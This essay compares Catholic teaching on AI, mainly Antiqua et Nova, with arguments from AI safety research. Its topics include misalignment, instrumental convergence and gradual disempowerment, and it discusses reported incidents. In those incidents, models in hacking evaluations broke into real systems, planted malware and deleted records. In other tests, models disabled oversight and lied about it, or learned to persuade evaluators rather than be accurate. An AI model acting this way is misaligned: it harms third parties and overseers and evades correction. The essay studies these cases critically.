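Concentrated power helps explain who could do great harm with AI. Francis uses the technocratic paradigm to explain why decent people might go along with that harm.

Pope Francis defined the technocratic paradigm in *Laudato si* as a way of approaching the world (paragraph 106). Someone with this outlook uses logical and scientific procedures to control an object, and treats it as formless material, completely open to manipulation. Earlier generations also intervened in nature, but Francis thought they mostly worked with what it offered. He complained that power had grown without a matching growth in "human responsibility, values and conscience" (105), and that the economy accepts every technical advance with a view to profit (109). He wrote that seeking only a technical remedy for each environmental problem hides the deeper problems (111).

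Antiqua et Nova adds in paragraph 54 that the technocratic paradigm often sets dignity and fraternity aside in the name of efficiency. Paragraph 68 applies this to work, arguing that if AI makes human labour economically worthless, a society that cares only about efficiency will come to see people as a cost to cut.

At the hospital, this can happen without anyone being greedy or cruel. The managers have a fixed budget, and a salesman promises that his software will stretch it. It can happen simply because nobody at the meeting asks whether the patients who cost little last year were well.

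This idea is easy to overuse. Efficiency in a hospital often means that more sick people get treated, and the dicasteries allow for this by objecting only to decisions based "predominantly" on efficiency. The idea is also in tension with their emphasis on personal responsibility. Francis wrote that using technology as a mere instrument is now "inconceivable", because its internal logic tends to dominate the people who use it (108). If he was right, the hospital's managers have at least a partial excuse. But he also insisted that people are still free to limit and direct technology (112), and gave the example of small producers' cooperatives that adopt less polluting methods.

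### Idols that speak

Paragraphs 104 to 106 make the argument in its most theological form. Antiqua et Nova says that humanity is increasingly ceding control of resources to machines, and that some people look to AI for meaning or fulfilment. It says that putting something humans have made in God's place is idolatry, which the Bible forbids. AI could be more seductive than older idols, it says, because AI can speak, or at least appears to, unlike the idols in Psalm 115, which have mouths but cannot speak.

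Antiqua et Nova calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity" because people build it, supply the material it learns from, and keep it running with their labour. People who revere it as a higher being are therefore worshipping humanity, which "becomes enslaved to its own work". A footnote quotes John Paul II's warning that, without moral understanding to guide them, the resources at humanity's disposal easily turn against people and oppress them.

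The slavery in this passage can arise without a machine that wants to rule. Suppose a city council comes to believe that its planning system is wiser than any councillor. It stops debating the system's recommendations, then stops hiring people who could check them, and after ten years it can no longer overrule the system. People made every decision that led to this. The dicasteries warn specifically against treating AI as an "Other" with which to share "existence and responsibilities", which is a religious form of the mistake Berdyaev complained about.

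This argument does not depend on AI being weak, because the quotation from the Book of Wisdom in paragraph 106 rests on the fact that a human being has life and an idol never does. Antiqua et Nova does not explain where sensible trust turns into worship. A patient who prefers a program's diagnosis because it is right more often than her doctor's is not committing idolatry. The council probably is, or nearly is, but people could disagree about when its trust became worship.

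### What the dicasteries want done

The note's remedies are less developed than its diagnosis. Paragraph 46 calls for algorithms that are trustworthy, secure, robust and transparent, for regulation that keeps all legal entities accountable for the use of AI "and all its consequences", and for users to avoid depending on AI too much. Paragraph 110 calls for people to evaluate each application in its context and to respond according to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do well. It gives a role to individuals, families, civil society, companies, institutions, governments and international organisations, but assigns none of them particular tasks.

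Making companies accountable for all consequences sounds like strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not at fault. The dicasteries don't say whether they mean that, so a legislator could not draft a bill from their statement. Courts have had to be more exact, and Hilbert describes an American case in which a judge held that the law protecting platforms from liability for what they publish does not protect their design decisions, such as beauty filters and features that maximise engagement. The first such case to reach a jury ended in damages against Meta and Google.

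*Antiqua et Nova* has good reasons to leave liability rules to national parliaments, because it addresses the whole Church. It also objects twice to concentrated power but proposes no competition law, public ownership or limit on company size, and that omission is harder to excuse. Francis went a little further in *Laudato si'*, where he wrote that societies must occasionally restrain those with greater resources and financial power so that others have real economic freedom (129).

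Paragraph 110 also says that people cannot always predict the effects of AI at the start, and recommends responding appropriately as those effects become clearer. This advice suits the hospital's ranking tool, because researchers can measure its bias and its designers can replace cost with a better guide to need, but it would be poor advice for a mistake that people could not undo.

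## How does the note compare with arguments about misalignment and loss of control?

Many AI safety researchers worry about that kind of mistake. They think a company where nobody means harm could still build an AI system that works against people and that nobody can stop. *Antiqua et Nova* comes close to this worry in paragraph 45.

### The safety argument

A recent source for the argument is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to this review of the evidence, which grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England.

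The argument begins with how companies make AI systems. Engineers run a training process that adjusts a chatbot until it scores well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and they can't fully predict how it will behave.

Training sometimes rewards the wrong thing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate. A system can also learn the wrong thing from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location.

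The next step in the argument is that a capable system with an aim its makers didn't intend may have reason to keep resources and avoid correction, almost whatever that aim is. Suppose an AI system runs a shipping company's fleet and aims only to cut fuel costs. It can't cut costs if the company switches it off or retrains it to aim at something else, so avoiding both would serve its aim. More money and computing power would help too. The same is true of a great many other aims, and safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. A version of the idea appears in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists "resistance to goal modification" and "power-seeking behaviour" among the possible sources of loss of control, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025).

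The final step in the argument is that the harm might be permanent. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as when AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. To cause this, a system would need the ability to evade oversight and carry out long plans, a tendency to use that ability against people's wishes, and enough access to do damage. Engineers usually make a technology safer by studying its failures and fixing them, but they can't do this if they are no longer able to change the system.

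Arguments about misalignment and loss of control don't require AI to be conscious. A chess program, for example, can take a player's queen without wanting anything. Bengio and colleagues define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and they state that their definitions assume nothing about whether AI systems have experiences.

Experts disagree about how likely this is. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. But Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for such scenarios, though it treats this as a reason to keep monitoring.

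The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from having a reason to resist correction to actually resisting it, because training might also give a system a strong disposition to accept being switched off. The argument shows that decent intentions don't rule out a catastrophe, but it can't be used to estimate how probable one is.

### Paragraph 45

Antiqua et Nova accepts much of the argument about misalignment in paragraph 45, including that people may lose some of their control over AI as it learns more independently. The paragraph doesn't mention malicious people, and its closing question, about making AI work for people and not against them, is a fair statement of what safety researchers call the alignment problem.

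The conflict is over the claim that these systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". The systems that learned to convince their evaluators fit this description, because the researchers wanted accuracy but had in effect assigned them the goal of winning approval. The agent that ignored the coin doesn't fit, because nobody assigned it the goal of reaching an empty spot. The dicasteries could reply that its designers established the process that produced this goal, as the paragraph also says. That is true, and it may make the designers responsible for the goal, but it doesn't mean they chose it.

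The difference affects how people would check an AI system. The dicasteries call it essential "to identify the objectives given to AI systems". An inspector who took this literally would ask the developers what they had told the system to do. A safety researcher would also test the finished system in unfamiliar situations, in case it had learned to do something else.

Antiqua et Nova treats responsibility and objectives as separate matters in paragraph 45, which begins "In addition to determining who is responsible". It is less careful in paragraph 102, where it goes from calling AI an extension of human power to focusing mainly on the danger from malicious people. Whoever is responsible for a harm can be different from what could cause it.

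Suppose a virus escapes from a laboratory because a technician failed to seal a container. The technician is responsible, and perhaps her director is too, but the virus isn't. A doctor trying to contain the outbreak still needs to know how the virus spreads and mutates, and learning this doesn't excuse the technician.

Antiqua et Nova quotes Berdyaev against people who shift responsibility onto machines, but a researcher who concludes that misalignment caused an AI accident isn't doing that. If anything, her explanation makes it harder for the next developer to plead ignorance. We also can't infer how much damage an AI system can do from the fact that it isn't a moral agent.

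### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed a real case to which both questions can be applied. Its models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Another company had built the tests, in which a model had to retrieve a secret piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released products.

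Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) made three of the incidents public on 30 July. In September, Anthropic published an alignment assessment that added a fourth:

| Model | Outcome | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put malicious software in a public repository, from which 15 systems installed it, and entered a security company's database | Disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real |
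| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated third-party accounts | Misread the evidence at first, but stopped after concluding that the systems were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but did not check whether it had permission |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet examined in the same depth |

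In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the simulation. By September, it described the behaviour as misaligned and identified two problems. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

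The evidence against Mythos 5 is the most worrying. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers re-ran it from points partway through the incident and added clearer signs that the internet was real, but this made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

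The note's account of responsibility applies well to these events. The company that built the tests is responsible for the misconfiguration. Anthropic is responsible for training the models, for running them without safeguards, and for using tests whose instructions didn't state which systems were off limits. Nobody wanted to harm the organisations that the models entered, so this wasn't the kind of misuse the dicasteries describe in paragraph 102.

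Paragraph 45 holds up fairly well too. The models were pursuing a goal that humans had assigned, Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond it, and they didn't try to hide what they had done. But Opus 4.7 still deleted a company's records. This suggests that the dicasteries' claim depends heavily on the word "ultimately", because a system can have the right final goal and do things along the way that nobody would have approved.

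Someone who asked only which human was at fault might fix the misconfiguration and stop there. This would have helped, since Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four incidents. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate case from August, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave it internet access. Better isolation can keep a reckless model off the internet, but it doesn't make the model less reckless when someone connects it on purpose.

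The incidents support the beginning of the safety argument much better than the end. Training produced behaviour that Anthropic hadn't intended, its checks before release didn't reveal anything so severe, and it couldn't find a single root cause. The incidents provide only a little evidence of instrumental convergence, in that Mythos 5 looked for money to help it with the task. Anthropic reported no attempt to evade oversight. The research model stopped on its own, but this may have been luck, because it usually carried on in re-runs.

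No one lost control in the sense that Bengio and colleagues mean either, but oversight was poor. One incident took place in January, and Anthropic found it only in August. One type of monitor that the company tested afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. These runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, although Bengio and colleagues had written in February that AI agents reliably failed at longer tasks.

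Anthropic is assessing its own products and has an interest in how serious the incidents look. It has signed an agreement with METR, which evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation with access to transcripts and staff.

The dicasteries might object to calling a machine reckless. In paragraph 59 they complain that practitioners' language tends to anthropomorphise AI and so blurs the line between human and machine. But Anthropic defines recklessness by what a model tends to do, so a model can be reckless in this sense without deserving blame. Anthropic also conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said, and the dicasteries would presumably agree.

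### Does denying that AI can think hide the danger?

Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* repeats the note's view of intelligence, and critics have blamed that view for the encyclical's silence on existential risk. In paragraph 98, Leo writes that AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built", because developers create a framework within which the intelligence "grows", and that much of what happens inside them is still unknown. The safety argument starts from more or less the same premise. But in paragraph 99 he warns against equating AI with human intelligence, writing that AI systems imitate some of its functions, often faster, but have no body, feelings or moral conscience and "do not understand what they produce".

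Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, welcomed much of the encyclical, including paragraph 98. But in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI* (2026), he called it bizarre that such a wide-ranging document never discusses the risk from a misaligned superintelligence. He thinks paragraph 99 is the best clue to why. Someone who believes AI merely imitates intelligence may easily assume it will never be capable enough to challenge humanity. Häggström calls this position "intelligence denial".

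Häggström compares the note's position with that of secular critics who dismiss chatbots as "just predicting the next word". He replies to these critics that a human brain is just particles bumping into each other, yet intelligence emerges from it. He admits that a pope can reject the comparison, since Catholics believe that people also have immortal souls. He thinks this view is mistaken but coherent.

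The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism in *RTMH* (2026), his paragraph-by-paragraph commentary on the encyclical. He praises paragraph 98 but considers much of paragraph 99 assertion without evidence. He argues that Leo avoids having to discuss existential risk by implying that AI will always be a mere tool. Mowshowitz also quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who wants the Church to consider what people should do once they are no longer the smartest entities on the planet. Ball doesn't want it to grant AI a soul or feelings.

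Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the internal structure of its models, spoke at the encyclical's Vatican presentation. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he agreed with the pope that the models are mysterious in important ways, even to the people who train them. He said his team keeps finding internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He said he didn't know what this meant, and asked for continued discernment.

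Mowshowitz and Häggström both take this as a polite disagreement with paragraph 99. That is reasonable, but Olah never mentioned the paragraph, and he qualified his claim with the word "functionally". The dicasteries could accept that an AI system has a state that works like fear and still deny that the system is afraid, just as they grant in footnote 10 that an AGI could appear truly intelligent. Olah didn't discuss extinction or loss of control either.

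All three were responding to the encyclical, but the criticism that it draws an unsupported contrast between human and machine intelligence applies to the note as well. In paragraphs 30 to 35, Antiqua et Nova draws the same contrast between a machine that processes data and a person whose understanding comes from a body, relationships and a history. One of Mowshowitz's smaller objections also applies. He thinks it is impossible to make someone account for every decision an AI system makes, because the systems are as opaque as human minds, and that demanding this amounts to banning AI from making decisions. Antiqua et Nova asks for something close to this accountability in paragraph 44.

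The charge that this view leads the Church to overlook existential risk is much harder to make against the note. The dicasteries deny that AI can think, but they still write in paragraph 101 that the danger to humanity's survival "demands serious attention". Leo is also a counterexample, since he told reporters in September, four months after he published paragraph 99, that AI must never reach a point where it could destroy humanity.

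Häggström could fairly answer that a single paragraph, in a section on warfare, isn't much attention. Calling AI a tool makes it natural to look for the danger in whoever uses it, as the dicasteries do in paragraph 102. So their view of intelligence may have affected where they looked, though it didn't stop them from seeing the danger.

But that view doesn't require the dicasteries to look only there. The safety argument depends on a system that pursues goals competently, and they grant in paragraph 30 that AI operates by "achieving goals" and making decisions. They could accept the rest of the argument without changing what they say about the soul. They could also ask Ball's question, since a person can ask what to do about a machine that outperforms humanity without settling whether it understands anything.

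### Losing power without a rebellion

The note and the safety literature are closest on the subject of power. In January 2025, the same month as the note, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control without any AI system rebelling or any sudden jump in capability. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less power to insist because strikes no longer work. Companies that grow rich through automation can then lobby for laws that favour more of it. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent, and they count it as an existential catastrophe.

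Bengio and colleagues use the term "passive" loss of control for cases in which people come to rely on AI for decisions and important social functions. The dicasteries describe the beginning of this when they warn against ceding control of resources to machines and depending too much on AI. Their fear that an efficient society would stop valuing people whose labour it no longer needed also fits this description. Kulveit and colleagues add that those people would have lost most of their means of objecting.

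Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025. Someone who wants to seize a country has always needed many other people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials sometimes refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove this obstacle. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about systems built to be loyal to a single leader, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful AI. They recommend, among other things, that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups and that outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties.

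The dicasteries' objection that autonomous weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgment also matters politically. A conscript ordered to fire on a crowd may judge the order wrong and refuse, whereas an army of machines would fire unless its makers had trained it to refuse.

A coup of this kind would be misuse, and the AI might be perfectly aligned with the person giving the orders. The note's order of concern therefore suits a coup better than a laboratory accident. But the footnote to paragraph 102 focuses on terrorists, whereas the culprit in a coup would probably be a president, a general or the head of an AI company. Paragraph 53 is more relevant because it warns that a few powerful companies could manipulate "the democratic process".

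Gradual disempowerment is harder for *Antiqua et Nova* to address because it can happen without a culprit. A finance director might replace forty clerks with software, and a ministry might let an AI system draft its regulations because the drafts are better. The person responsible for each decision can explain and defend it, as paragraph 44 requires. But nobody decides that people should lose their influence, and no official or company could prevent that loss alone.
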